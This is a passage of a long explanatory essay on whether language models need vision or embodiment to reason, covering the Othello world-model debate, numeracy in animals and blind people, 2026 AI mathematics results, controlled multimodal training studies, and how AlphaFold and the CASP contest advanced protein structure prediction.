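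Researchers trained a model on lists of Othello moves and then recovered the state of the board from the model's internal activity. Some people take this as evidence that language models build a model of the world. Spiegel replies that a list of moves completely determines the board, whereas a description in words never completely determines a room. The Othello model had also learned unreliable shortcuts, such as treating square B4 as empty if it hadn't appeared in the list before A4. Spiegel suspects that a language model may similarly avoid saying "the fridge is in the apple" by following elaborate rules about words, without any idea of how big a fridge is.

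Spiegel thinks adding images and video doesn't fix this, because developers usually train separate parts for text, images and actions and then connect them. Each part keeps its own way of interpreting the shared internal code, so nothing guarantees that they represent a cup in the same way. The combined model also copies concepts that people have already formed instead of learning how to form new ones. Spiegel would prefer a system that uses the same perceptual machinery to read words and see objects, uses the same action machinery to write and move, and learns by interacting with its surroundings. He accepts that this would be less efficient.

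Mathematics belongs with Othello in his distinction between floors and Othello, since a proof fits on paper. The complaint about shortcuts also has less force here, because a proof that a computer has checked line by line is valid however the model came up with it. The complaint about concepts is harder to answer. Inventing the idea of a prime number is different from proving something about primes, and a model trained on text learns the idea from that text instead of inventing it.

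### Sight without algebra and algebra without sight

Many animals see well but never learn algebra. *Sensitivity to geometric shape regularity in humans and baboons* (Sablé-Meyer, Fagot and colleagues, 2021) shows that baboons lack a sensitivity to regular shapes that people have. People and baboons looked for the odd one out among several four-sided shapes. People found the task much easier when the other shapes were squares or rectangles than when they were irregular, and this was true of both French preschoolers and Himba adults in Namibia with little schooling. Baboons learned the task but did no better with regular shapes. An image-recognition network behaved more like the baboons, while a model had to represent properties such as right angles and parallel sides as symbols to match the human results.

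Baboons also have different brains from people, so this doesn't show what sight could teach another kind of learner. *Number without a language model* (Spaepen, Coppola and colleagues, 2011) avoids that problem. It tested deaf adults in Nicaragua who could see normally but had never learned a conventional language, and communicated with gestures they had made up at home. They handled money and lived among people who counted, but did not consistently hold up the right number of fingers for groups larger than three. They had seen sets of objects all their lives without learning exact larger numbers. The study had only four such participants, and because they had also missed out on school, language may not account for the whole difference.

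Many blind people have what these adults lacked. Nicholas Saunderson lost his sight to smallpox at about age one, and in 1711 became Lucasian Professor of Mathematics at Cambridge, a post Isaac Newton had held. Bernard Morin, blind from age six, helped work out how to turn a sphere inside out without creasing it, if the surface is allowed to pass through itself.

Ordinary blind people provide similar evidence, which is useful because a few exceptional mathematicians could be misleading. In *Numerical cognition is resilient to dramatic changes in early sensory experience*, Kanjlia, Feigenson and Bedny (2018) tested how precisely people blind from birth and blindfolded sighted people could estimate number from sounds. The two groups were equally precise. In both, people with a more precise sense of number also tended to be better at arithmetic, so that link can't depend on having seen collections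 of things.

Mathematical ability can therefore develop without vision, though touch may take its place. Saunderson calculated with pins on a board that he read by touch, and Morin made clay models of the sphere's intermediate stages. Helen Keller, who lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, passed college entrance examinations in algebra and geometry. She built the figures from bent wires on a cushion.

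### What the senses contribute

Babies can tell quantities apart almost from birth. In *Newborn infants perceive abstract numbers*, Izard, Sann and colleagues (2009) played newborns strings of either 4 or 12 syllables and then showed them pictures of 4 or 12 objects. The babies looked longer at the picture with the matching number. Since the objects did not resemble the sounds, the babies were apparently matching number itself. Rhesus monkeys can go further with training. Brannon and Terrace (1998) taught them to touch groups of one to four shapes in ascending order, and the monkeys then correctly ordered groups of five to nine.

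Animals can also solve problems step by step without words. Antikythera's *Generality* gives the example of Portia spiders, which make up for small brains by working slowly, in many tiny steps. It presumes that they use "something like chains of thought". In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun points to babies of about eight months who repeatedly throw toys off a high chair and watch them fall. He thinks that they are testing a rule, and that a helium balloon fascinates them because it breaks the rule.

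These abilities fall well short of mathematics. An approximate sense of number is enough to tell 4 from 12 but not 412 from 413, and monkeys have shown no sign of considering whether the numbers end. Much of this sense may also have evolved rather than been learned, since a two-day-old infant has had little chance to learn it. Still, number has some basis in perception, contrary to the simplest form of the objection.

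In *Where Mathematics Comes From* (2000), the linguist George Lakoff and the cognitive scientist Rafael Núñez argue that all of mathematics grows from bodily experience, which people use as a source of metaphors for abstract ideas. Adding is like putting two piles together, a set is like a container, and numbers are like places along a path. On that path, multiplying by −1 is a half-turn around zero, so doing it twice brings you back to where you started.

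This is a plausible account of how people grasp negative numbers. But the metaphors also mislead, and people need something other than bodily experience to find out where. For example, removing half the objects from a pile leaves fewer objects, but if you remove the odd numbers from the whole numbers, the remaining even numbers can still be paired one to one with the complete set. Even if Lakoff and Núñez are right about people, a model may be able to learn the same metaphors from text, which is full of sums that "add up" and values that "approach" zero. Video of someone walking along a path also doesn't give a model the experience of walking along it.

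Diagrams are perhaps the best case for perception in mathematics. They can show why consecutive odd numbers, starting from one, add up to squares. Three dots wrapped around two sides of a single dot make a two-by-two square, and five more wrapped around that make a three-by-three square. Many people find this more convincing than the algebra. But to be sure the pattern holds for the thousandth layer, you have to notice that each layer needs exactly two more dots than the last, which is reasoning about the picture. Diagrams can also hide gaps in a proof. Euclid's first proposition relies on two circles crossing, which is obvious from the drawing but doesn't follow from his axioms.

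The forum post *LLMs are stuck in Plato's cave* compares learning from text alone to staring at a Korean leaflet without knowing any Korean. Its author's intuition is that many new kinds of input would give models new abilities. The author also doubts that a sense of smell would help an AI write code, though it might well improve the AI's cooking. That roughly fits the objection. Vision is more likely than smell to help with mathematics because geometry and graphs are partly visual, but it is much less clear how it would help with a proof about primes.

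### The proofs of 2026

It is no longer reasonable to list mathematics and careful logic among the weak points of language models, as it was when Rothschild wrote *Language and Thought* in 2024. Live Science reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics, on September 8, and that about 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The problem is whether the equations for the flow of fluids such as water can break down. The computer-checked proof shows that they can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force.

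This success was one of many. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (December 2026), djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved in the previous six months, during a wave of AI results. That was more than the total for 1992 to 2025. Counterexamples, which a program might find by searching, made up only a fifth of AI's results among the top 300 problems.

The Navier–Stokes result is especially telling because it shows that a system can discover important mathematics about fluid flow that no recording of a flow contains. In the proof, the fluid reaches infinite speed, which real water never does, so no camera could record the event. The equations describe an idealized fluid, and a system can follow it to the point where it breaks down only by working with symbols. The program that checks the proof also needs only the symbols.

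These results also show the limits of Levine's copying explanation. Copying may explain how a language model first acquires the concept of a fraction or a proof, but nobody had published a solution to Navier–Stokes for a model to copy. Models can combine the moves they learned from people in new ways, and a checker can reject the combinations that fail. It is uncertain how much of the Navier–Stokes result was new. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, while OpenAI denies having seen that work. Because people had already stated the problem and defined its terms, the result doesn't answer Spiegel's question about where new concepts come from.

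The proofs of 2026 don't show that text alone was enough, either. Developers also train frontier models on images, and the geometry a model learned from them could have helped it choose a promising construction, as clay helped Morin. AlphaGeometry's language model was trained without images, but it worked in only one small area of mathematics. To find out whether images help with reasoning more broadly, researchers have to train otherwise identical models with and without them.

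## Does training on images and video improve reasoning in words?

Two teams trained such pairs of models in 2026. Tong and colleagues, at Meta and New York University, measured how video and captioned images affect a model's predictions of text. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch*, by Wu, Wu and colleagues at Tencent and the Chinese University of Hong Kong, measured this and also tested reasoning. Visual data barely changed text prediction in either study. In the second, it probably helped with written questions about mazes and maps, and possibly with simple arithmetic problems, but not with harder mathematics or logic.

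Most multimodal models can't be used to tell whether training on images and video improves reasoning in words, because developers start with a finished language model. They attach a network that turns pictures into lists of numbers, then continue training on captioned images. Suppose a model's score on a written mathematics test rises from 60 percent to 63 percent after this added training. The pictures may have helped, but so may the captions or the extra training itself. A score that stays at 60 percent is no clearer, since a model that has already learned a skill from trillions of words has little left to gain from pictures.

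A from-scratch comparison removes this head start. Both models begin with random parameters and have the same design, but only one gets visual data as well as text. If both train on the same amount of text, the one with visual data uses more computing power, so matching the computing power means giving it less text. Both teams mainly kept the text equal, which gave their multimodal models the advantage of more training. Pictures gave almost no benefit in the BabyLM contest, but its models trained on at most 100 million words, and the 2026 models trained on thousands of times as many.

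### Predicting text with and without pictures

Adding 520 billion tokens of raw video to the same amount of text barely changed how well Tong and colleagues' model predicted text, even though training took about twice as much computing power. Adding captioned images instead made text prediction slightly worse.

The researchers blame the captions, not the pictures, for the damage to text prediction. Captions are an unusual kind of writing, and a model trained on billions of them shifts slightly toward that style. To check this, the researchers measured how much three sets of captions differed from ordinary web text, on a scale where zero means no difference. Captions from the web scored 0.196, captions for stock photographs 0.215, and captions written by another model 0.286. The two sets with higher scores also damaged text prediction more. Three sets of captions are limited evidence, but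 the explanation fits the video result, because the models trained on video had exactly the same training text as the text-only model.

The direction of these small effects also depends on the model's design. In a separate set of runs, the team compared dense models, which use all their parameters on every token, with mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small processing blocks, called experts, and send each token through only a few of them. Among the dense models, the multimodal one did slightly better on web text, with a perplexity of 13.3 against 13.6 for the text-only one. The text-only model did better when both used mixture-of-experts, with 12.0 against 12.3. Both gaps are worth about 0.03 bits per token.

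Tong and colleagues measured the models' text ability only by perplexity, which could miss an improvement in reasoning. If a model learned to get the final answer right in every worked arithmetic problem, its perplexity on web pages would barely change, because very few of the tokens on those pages are in such answers.

### Arithmetic, logic and mazes

Wu and colleagues trained mixture-of-experts models of six sizes, with 71 million to 3 billion parameters active per token. Every model was trained on 250 billion tokens of text. Some were also trained on 25, 50 or 75 billion tokens of captioned web images and documents with pictures. These models had to learn to process images from pixels, without the kind of caption-trained image network that Tong and colleagues used by default.

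The table shows how the largest models did on written tests. GSM8K consists of grade-school word problems, MATH of competition problems, and BBH of varied puzzles, many of them logical. SpatialEval tests spatial reasoning. Each cell gives the final score in percent, followed in parentheses by the average score of the last three versions of the model that the researchers saved and tested during training.

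| Test | Text only | 25 billion multimodal tokens | 50 billion | 75 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 48.8 (48.2) | 50.5 (49.1) | 53.9 (52.5) | 52.4 (51.1) |
| MATH | 26.7 (24.4) | 25.6 (25.6) | 25.4 (24.9) | 26.3 (25.3) |
| BBH | 45.0 (42.7) | 43.6 (43.6) | 45.4 (44.2) | 40.8 (42.8) |
| SpatialEval | 36.0 (38.1) | 39.3 (39.2) | 38.0 (36.3) | 41.4 (42.2) |
| Average of all 16 tests | 44.8 (44.2) | 45.5 (44.8) | 45.2 (44.6) | 46.0 (45.7) |

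The overall average hardly changes, as Wu and colleagues say. The averages in parentheses are useful because single scores fluctuate. The text-only model, for example, scored 40.3 on SpatialEval, then 36.0 after another 25 billion tokens of training. Its final score is 5.5 points below that of the model trained on the most pictures, but its previous score was only about a point below that model's final score.

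MATH and BBH show no benefit. On GSM8K, all three multimodal models beat the text-only one. The same is true at the next size down, 874 million parameters, where the text-only model scored 25.0 and the others scored between 27.6 and 28.7. The four smaller sizes show no consistent difference. Wu and colleagues don't highlight the GSM8K result, and they appear to have trained each combination of size and data only once, so it could be partly luck.

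If the gain is real, it may come from the text rather than the pictures. The captions and documents contain human-authored text, which was the only part the models learned to predict. A web page that explains how to split a restaurant bill teaches the same arithmetic with or without its photograph of the restaurant. Training another model on the same pages with the pictures deleted would test this.

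Wu and colleagues emphasize the gain on two kinds of question in SpatialEval, both without images. One kind describes where places lie relative to each other, such as a bakery northeast of a bank and a school south of the bakery, and asks about the resulting map. The other is about finding a way through a maze. The researchers report that models trained on the most multimodal data did better on these questions than text-only models, and that the advantage was marginal at the two smallest sizes and widened in larger models.

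The gains do not rise steadily with model size. From the smallest model to the largest, the change in SpatialEval score with 75 billion multimodal tokens was −0.3, 2.3, 6.0, 9.1, 0.4 and 5.5 points. The model with 50 billion tokens also did slightly worse than the text-only one over its last three tests. Transfer to spatial questions still looks likely, since five of the six differences are positive and captions often mention what is above or beside what, but the claim that it grows with model size is weaker.

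### What a picture is worth in text

Wu and colleagues also estimated how much more total computing a multimodal model needs to predict text as well as a text-only model. The increase was 4.7 percent with 10 percent extra multimodal tokens, 9.8 percent with 20 percent extra, and 16.9 percent with 30 percent extra.

These figures imply how much text training the multimodal data can replace. Suppose the text-only model uses 100 units of computing. The model with 10 percent extra tokens needs 104.7 units, 95.2 for text and 9.5 for multimodal data. It therefore uses 4.8 fewer units on text, so each unit used on multimodal data replaced about half a unit of text training. With 30 percent extra tokens, each unit replaced just over a third of a unit.

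A measured rate like this is useful because estimates of the world's video in text tokens depend heavily on the conversion rate. But it applies to captions and illustrated documents, which contain text, and raw video would probably be worth much less. It also covers only text prediction, and a developer who wants a model to solve mazes might accept a worse rate.

### Removing a direction from the model

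A different kind of experiment looks for the influence of pictures inside a finished model. While a model processes text, it represents each token at each layer as a list of thousands of numbers, called a hidden state. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, averaged these lists over text tokens and over image tokens, and took the difference between the two averages as a direction that separates language from vision. They then gave the model questions in words alone and removed that direction from its hidden states:

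h ← h − α(h · v)v

where h is the hidden state, v is the direction, scaled to length one, and α is the share to remove. In a toy version with only two numbers per token, text might average (3, 1) and images (1, 1). The direction is then (1, 0), and removing all of it turns a hidden state of (2, 5) into (0, 5).

In Chameleon-7B, a model from Meta, this cut the score by 27.6 points on a test that asks whether a series of written steps and turns leads back to the start. The score on true-or-false logical expressions rose by 5.6 points. None of 101 random directions had a comparable effect. In Qwen3-VL-32B, a larger model from Alibaba, the researchers found big losses on written versions of classic tests of spatial imagination:

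| Written test, four answer options | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mental rotation, easy | 78% | 23% |
| Mental rotation, hard | 61% | 15% |
| Paper folding, easy | 89% | 50% |
| Perspective taking, easy | 54% | 32% |
| Perspective taking, hard | 62% | 36% |

The perspective-taking results are the most convincing because the model still completed nearly every answer but got more of them wrong. On mental rotation, the share of complete answers fell from 77 to 40 percent, so part of the decline came from unfinished answers.

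Chameleon's navigation score is harder to interpret. The question has only two possible answers, so a model that couldn't navigate would still score about 50 percent by guessing. Chameleon scored 41 percent before the change and about 14 percent after it. Another model, Emu3, fell from 42 percent to zero. Scores this low suggest that the models were often giving no usable answer, or systematically giving the wrong one.

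The direction also carries more than spatial information. Removing it from Qwen3-VL-32B cut the score for recalling the colors and materials of objects in a written description from 100 to 29 percent. Removing it from BAGEL, another of the ten models, lowered the GSM8K score by 53.6 points. But in one set of runs, removing it raised Qwen3-VL-32B's score on the navigation test by 39 points.

It is uncertain how much of this dependence comes from training on images. When Zhang and colleagues removed Chameleon's direction from the text-only LLaMA-7B, the navigation score fell by only 2 points, and they concluded that training on images had introduced the dependence. But Meta trained Chameleon from scratch, not from LLaMA-7B, so a direction that matters in Chameleon may not matter in LLaMA-7B, even though their designs are similar. The Qwen models allow a better comparison because Alibaba built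 Qwen2.5-VL on the text-only Qwen2.5-7B. Removing Qwen2.5-VL's direction from Qwen2.5-7B lowered scores on spatial tasks by 18.5 points more than on control tasks, so some of the dependence existed before training on images.

Even a clean result of this kind would show what a model relies on, not whether pictures made it better. Someone who learned arithmetic on an abacus may struggle without it, yet be no better at sums with it than someone who learned on paper. Zhang and colleagues' results make Wu and colleagues' spatial gains more believable because they suggest how such gains could arise, but they can't replace a comparison of scores.

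### From words to pictures

Transfer in the opposite direction, from text to images, is easier to find. Tong and colleagues trained models on every combination of 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 billion tokens of text and of captioned images. Adding text always improved image generation, but adding images barely affected text prediction. In another experiment, models trained on 20 billion tokens of questions about pictures and 80 billion tokens of ordinary text beat a model trained on 100 billion tokens of questions about pictures. Models trained with unlabeled video in place of the ordinary text also beat that model. Tong and colleagues note that the benefit from text agrees with earlier findings by Han and colleagues.

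Later stages of training show the same pattern. The French company Mistral trained its Magistral Medium model, which could already process images, using only written problems in mathematics and programming. The company used reinforcement learning, in which a program rewards a model for correct answers. *Magistral* (2025) reports that the model's score rose by 5 points to 70 percent on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with pictures, and by 12 points to 52.1 percent on a harder version that shows the whole question as an image. The biggest gains were on science questions that mostly need reasoning in words.

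In *What MLLMs Learn about When they Learn about Multimodal Reasoning*, Chung, Joshi and colleagues (2025) tried to separate reading diagrams from reasoning by describing geometry diagrams in words, so that a model could attempt the same problem in either form. Further training on written reasoning mainly improved results on the written problems, but their analysis suggests that it also helped models read diagrams, apparently because the models had learned to check their own work. Reinforcement learning on problems with pictures, without strong training on text first, gave only modest gains on either form.

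This asymmetry arises because questions about pictures are asked in words and the model has to reason about them in words, so a better grasp of language helps with nearly all of them, while a written algebra problem has no picture for visual training to help with. Tong and colleagues give a similar reason for their image results, since the image generators they tested work from written requests.

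The gains from text are also much larger. Magistral Medium's score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, rose from 27 to 74 percent. In a smaller Mistral model, training only on programming problems raised the AIME score from 32 to 50 percent. This transfer from one kind of written problem to another is several times as large as any gain in Wu and colleagues' table, although the models and tests differ.

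### Would larger models gain more?

Pictures might help more in models much larger than these, but training such a model well on both kinds of data could take a very large amount of visual data. Tong and colleagues estimated how a developer should divide computing power between a bigger model and more data. They trained models of several sizes on each of several computing budgets, found the size with the lowest error at each budget, and fitted

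N ∝ C^a and D ∝ C^b

where C is computing power, N the best number of parameters and D the best number of tokens. The two exponents add up to one because computing power is roughly proportional to N times D. For language in dense models, b was 0.53, close to the 0.55 implied by the Chinchilla fit. For vision it was 0.63, so a developer with more computing power should put more of it into data.

The small gap between these exponents matters a lot in large models. Combining the two formulas gives D ∝ N^(b/a). For language, b/a is 0.53/0.47, or about 1.13, and for vision it is 0.63/0.37, or about 1.70. The amount of visual data needed per token of text therefore grows as N^0.57. Going from 1 billion to 100 billion parameters multiplies it by 100^0.57, or 14, and going to a trillion multiplies it by 51. If a billion-parameter model did best with equal amounts of text and visual data, a trillion-parameter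 model would do best with 51 visual tokens for every token of text. Developers would have to train the model too little on vision or far more than necessary on language.

This gap is smaller in mixture-of-experts models, where b was 0.59 for language and 0.64 for vision. With those values, the same arithmetic gives much smaller increases. It gives almost no increase with Wu and colleagues' exponents, which also come from mixture-of-experts models.

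| Models | b for text | b for visual or multimodal data | Rise in relative need, 1 to 100 billion parameters | Rise, 1 billion to 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tong and colleagues, dense | 0.53 | 0.63 | 14 times | 51 times |
| Tong and colleagues, mixture-of-experts | 0.59 | 0.64 | 5 times | 10 times |
| Wu and colleagues, 30 percent extra multimodal data | 0.35 | 0.38 | 1.4 times | 1.6 times |
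| Wu and colleagues, 10 percent extra multimodal data | 0.35 | 0.31 | 0.7 times | 0.6 times |

Tong and colleagues measured their vision exponent on predicting pictures, while Wu and colleagues measured their multimodal exponent on predicting the words that go with pictures. The need for a lot of visual data may therefore come from learning to generate pictures, which a model that only has to reason about them could skip. But the teams' exponents for text differ even though both measured the same thing there, so the exponents also depend on the design and the fitting method.

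The figure of 51 is also sensitive to the fit. If the exponent for vision in dense models were 0.61 instead of 0.63, the increase at a trillion parameters would be about 20-fold. The projection extends far beyond the models in the main experiments, which used 1.5 billion parameters for each token.

Mixture-of-experts may limit transfer from pictures to text. In one such model that Tong and colleagues studied, most experts specialized in text, and those that handled pictures or both kinds of data were more common in the later layers. Even in simpler models, separate processing blocks for text and pictures lowered text perplexity from 15.93 to 15.13, although they also added parameters. If models do better when text and pictures share less of the network, pictures have fewer ways to affect how a model reasons about text. Researchers looking for the source of the spatial gains could start with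 the experts that handle both.

### The missing comparisons

Training from scratch with pictures probably improved answers to written spatial questions in models using up to 3 billion parameters per token, and may have improved grade-school arithmetic at 874 million and 3 billion. Zhang and colleagues found signs of a link between vision and written spatial reasoning in models of up to 32 billion parameters, but they didn't train matching models without pictures. Pictures did not improve competition mathematics or formal logic in any of these studies.

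Neither from-scratch study tested whether learning to predict video improves reasoning in words, which is the question that matters most to people who expect a lot from video. Tong and colleagues trained on raw video but didn't test reasoning in words. Wu and colleagues tested reasoning, but they trained on captioned images and illustrated documents, and their models never had to predict what a picture would show. A model that has to predict the next frame might learn things about motion and cause that theirs could not.

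A better experiment would train four models on the same text. One would get only that text, while the other three would also get illustrated documents, the same documents with the pictures removed, or raw video. The researchers would repeat each run several times, since single scores on these tests can vary by four points for no clear reason. They would then give every model the same reinforcement learning on written problems, a stage that both teams left out. Training on pictures might make no difference before that stage but still help a model improve during it.

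Such an experiment would also need larger models. Wu and colleagues' best model got about half of its grade-school problems right, so its results are a poor guide to whether pictures help far stronger systems with advanced mathematics.

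## How did protein structure models overtake human experts?

Training on pictures has so far done little for a model's reasoning in words, but a model can still be useful if its data contain something people can't read themselves. Protein structures are the best-known case. In 2020 AlphaFold 2, a program from Alphabet's AI company DeepMind, beat the world's specialist teams by a wide margin in a blind contest to predict them. It had learned from measurement data, including protein shapes that laboratories had solved and protein sequences derived from DNA reads.

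A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 common kinds, so biologists can write it as a string of letters. Most chains fold into a particular shape, which largely determines what the protein does. An enzyme, for example, has a pocket that fits the molecule it acts on. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* (Pearce and Zhang, 2021) credits the biochemist Christian Anfinsen with showing in the 1970s that the sequence determines the shape. Predicting the shape from the sequence remained an open problem for another half century.

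Laboratories can measure a protein's shape, for example by growing a crystal of it and recording how the crystal scatters X-rays, but a single protein can take months or years. They deposit the results in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. In 2021 it held about 180,000 structures, which covered less than 0.1 percent of the roughly 200 million known protein sequences. That share had fallen from 2 percent in 2004 because reading DNA had become so much easier than measuring structures.

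### Experts and servers

Since 1994, researchers have tested prediction methods every two years in a contest called CASP (Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction). The organizers collect proteins whose structures laboratories have solved but not published, or are about to solve, and release only the sequences. Lupas, Pereira and colleagues explain in *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (2021) that some earlier successes had probably involved proteins whose structures the predictors already knew. CASP's assessors also don't know which team sent which prediction.

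CASP separates expert groups from automatic servers. Expert groups typically have three weeks for each protein, while servers must return an answer within 72 hours (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2021, *Critical Assessment of Methods of Protein Structure Prediction (CASP)*). An expert can use any software, compare its outputs and correct whatever looks wrong. The 2026 round had 195 expert groups and 74 servers (CASP, 2026).

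A program clearly outperforms human experts if it runs as a server, with nobody checking its output, and scores higher than the expert groups. Moult, Fidelis and colleagues (2007) reported in *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* that servers were already catching up in the seventh round. AlphaFold 2's victory in 2020 didn't quite meet this definition, because DeepMind entered it as an expert group and submitted no server predictions. Its rivals had help from servers. For one protein, 12 of the 20 highest-ranked groups submitted as their best answer the output of a public server run by the Chinese company Tencent, some with minor changes.

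### Positions that change together

AlphaFold 2 relies on a clue that biologists had known about for decades. As *Starting at Go* explains, amino acids that touch in the folded protein tend to change together during evolution, even if they are far apart in the chain.

Suppose a positively charged amino acid, lysine (K), touches a negatively charged one, glutamate (E), and their attraction helps hold the protein together. A mutation that turns the K into an E leaves two negative charges that repel each other. The protein may then work badly until another mutation turns the original E into a K. Over hundreds of millions of years, the surviving versions will mostly have opposite charges at these two positions.

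Here are three positions of an invented protein in four species. L and V are uncharged amino acids.

| Species | Position 2 | Position 5 | Position 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | K | L | E |
| Frog | E | L | K |
| Oak | K | V | E |
| Yeast | E | V | K |

We can measure how closely two positions are linked by counting K and L as +1 and E and V as −1, multiplying the two values in each row, and adding up the results. Positions 2 and 9 give −1 − 1 − 1 − 1 = −4, the strongest link possible with four species. Positions 2 and 5 give 1 − 1 − 1 + 1 = 0, and so do positions 5 and 9. The sequences therefore suggest that positions 2 and 9 touch, although nobody has measured the protein's shape.

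Real sequences are harder to interpret than this example. If the two species with K at position 2 were a human and a chimpanzee, both might have inherited the same letters from a recent ancestor, so close relatives provide little independent evidence. Links can also be indirect. If positions 2 and 9 have opposite charges in 90 percent of species, and so do positions 9 and 14, then positions 2 and 14 will have the same charge in about 82 percent (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), even if they never touch.

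Indirect links of this kind made predictions from co-evolution unreliable for years. Around 2010, researchers began to analyze all pairs of positions at once to separate direct links from indirect ones. In this example, once you know position 9, knowing position 2 doesn't help you predict position 14, so the link between 2 and 14 must be indirect. Neural networks then improved on these statistical methods. DeepMind's original AlphaFold used neural networks to win the 2018 contest, although it made the best prediction for only about a third of the targets.

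### From sequences to a shape

For a new protein, AlphaFold 2 starts by searching databases for related sequences. One database covers 2.2 billion protein sequences, including some from soil and marine catalogs (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021, *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold*). The program lines up the matches in a table called an alignment, with one row per sequence and one column per position. It also looks up the structures of a few related proteins if laboratories have solved any.

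Alongside the alignment, the network keeps a grid with a cell for every pair of positions. A protein of 300 amino acids has a grid of 300 by 300 cells, and each cell holds a list of numbers describing how two amino acids relate in space. The network updates the alignment and the grid together in a series of 48 blocks. To update the grid, it multiplies pairs of columns from the alignment and adds up the results over the rows, much as in the example, but with learned lists of numbers for each amino acid instead of +1 and −1. The grid also influences which positions the network combines when it updates the alignment. A suspected contact can therefore change how the network processes the sequences, which may strengthen or weaken the evidence for that contact.

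The network also updates the grid in triangles. If amino acid A is 4 ångströms (Å, ten-billionths of a meter) from B, and B is 4 Å from C, then A and C can't be more than 8 Å apart. If the cell for A and C points to a distance of 15 Å, at least one of the three cells must be wrong. The network adjusts each cell using the cells for the other two sides of its triangles, which pushes the grid toward distances that could all exist in one object.

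The last part of the network turns the grid into a shape. It treats each amino acid as a rigid piece with a position and an orientation. All the pieces start at the same point, facing the same way, and the network moves and turns them in repeated steps. It can break the chain as it does so, which lets it improve one part without moving the rest. The whole network then takes its own output as input and repeats the process. For one protein from the virus that causes Covid-19, the predicted structure changed several times before settling.

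The network also gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which estimates how well the distances around it will match an experiment. In a test on 10,795 newer structures, a protein's average score had a correlation of 0.76 with its actual accuracy.

DeepMind used this score to turn sequences without known structures into training data. After training one network, the team used it to predict structures for about 356,000 sequences and kept the confident predictions. It then trained a new network from scratch, taking three-quarters of the examples from these predictions and a quarter from the Protein Data Bank. The team often gave the new network only part of each protein and fewer related sequences, so it had to predict the same structure from less evidence. This training made the new network considerably more accurate without any newly measured structures.

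### Protein language models

AlphaFold 2 was also trained to fill in hidden letters in the alignment. Protein language models rely mainly on this kind of task. They train on huge numbers of separate sequences, much as a language model trains on text, except that nobody wrote these sequences. In the invented protein above, a model can fill in a hidden E more accurately if it has learned the link between positions 2 and 9, so training it to reduce its error also teaches it evidence about contacts.

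*How the technologies behind self‐driving cars, social networks, ChatGPT, and DALL‐E2* lists ESMFold and OmegaFold, two structure predictors built on protein language models. They save time by storing patterns in their parameters instead of looking up an alignment for each new protein. Callaway and Naddaf (2026) report in *New protein-folding AI vastly expands on Alphafold's efforts* that ESMFold's successor, ESMFold2, has generated an open atlas that greatly expands on AlphaFold's collection of structures. But the atlas contains predictions, so it doesn't add to the archive of measured structures.

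### The 2020 contest

CASP's main score, GDT_TS, measures how closely a predicted backbone matches the real one. After lining up the two structures, the assessors find the percentage of amino acids that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 Å of their true positions, and average the four percentages. If 60 percent lie within 1 Å, 80 percent within 2, 90 percent within 4 and 100 percent within 8, the score is (60 + 80 + 90 + 100)/4 = 82.5. A score around 20 is close to random, and 50 means the overall fold is right. Because experiments have errors too, CASP's organizers consider anything above about 90 competitive with experiment.

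AlphaFold 2's median score was 92.4. About two-thirds of the 96 targets had a prediction that scored above 90, and other groups beat AlphaFold 2 on only four. Its median backbone error was 0.96 Å, less than the width of a carbon atom. The next best entry had a median error of 2.8 Å. On the hardest targets, which had no detectable relatives of known structure, about 30 percent of the best predictions scored above 90 and 75 percent scored at least 80.

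The results were so good that one of the assessors, Nick Grishin, said the group had either nearly solved the problem or cheated. Lupas and colleagues could settle the question with a protein whose structure was still unsolved, so no one could have leaked it. They had collected X-ray data from the protein but had failed for almost a decade to work out its structure, because X-ray detectors lose part of the information. A sufficiently accurate model can supply what is missing. AlphaFold 2's prediction was good enough to solve the structure, while other groups' predictions had too many local errors.

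AlphaFold 2 was also accurate outside the contest. Jumper and colleagues tested it on 3,144 newer protein chains without close relatives in the training data, too many to adjust by hand, and found a median backbone error of 1.46 Å.

### Where the contest stands now

In 2024 a server finally outscored the expert groups. *Progress and Bottlenecks for Deep Learning in Computational Structure Biology* (Kryshtafovych, Schwede and colleagues, 2025), an overview of that year's CASP16 round, reports that Yang-Server had the highest scores of any entrant on both single proteins and protein complexes. It combined versions of AlphaFold with more careful searches for related sequences. Most of its rivals also used AlphaFold, so the result shows that expert judgment no longer added a clear advantage on top of the program, but not what people could do without it.

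DeepMind's newer model, AlphaFold 3, also predicts how proteins bind to DNA, RNA and small molecules. For proteins it is only a modest improvement. Elofsson (2025), in *AlphaFold3 at CASP16*, found it slightly better than AlphaFold 2 on protein complexes, but the difference disappeared when AlphaFold 2 generated a very large number of candidates. The 2024 results varied greatly with what the groups had to predict:

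| What groups had to predict | Result in 2024 |
|---|---|
| Single proteins | No wrong folds; accuracy near the limit set by experimental error |
| Protein complexes | About 0.8 out of 1 for contacts between chains |
| Antibodies and similar molecules bound to their targets | Poor on three of eight targets, even for the best group |
| Small molecules bound to familiar drug targets | About half of AlphaFold 3's predictions within roughly 1 Å |
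| RNA | Poor unless a related structure was known; deep learning no better than older methods |
| Molecules with several distinct shapes | Accurate structure of a new shape for one of ten targets |

The failure on antibodies fits the way the models work. A protein and its longstanding partner evolve together across many species, which leaves linked changes in their sequences that the models can use. An antibody develops within one person or animal in response to an infection, so there is no such record of how it fits its target. According to *Assessment of Protein Complex Predictions in CASP16*, more than 30 percent of complexes were highly challenging, particularly those of antibodies, and each group correctly predicted only about a quarter of these. The best group on antibodies combined AlphaFold with an older physics-based method.

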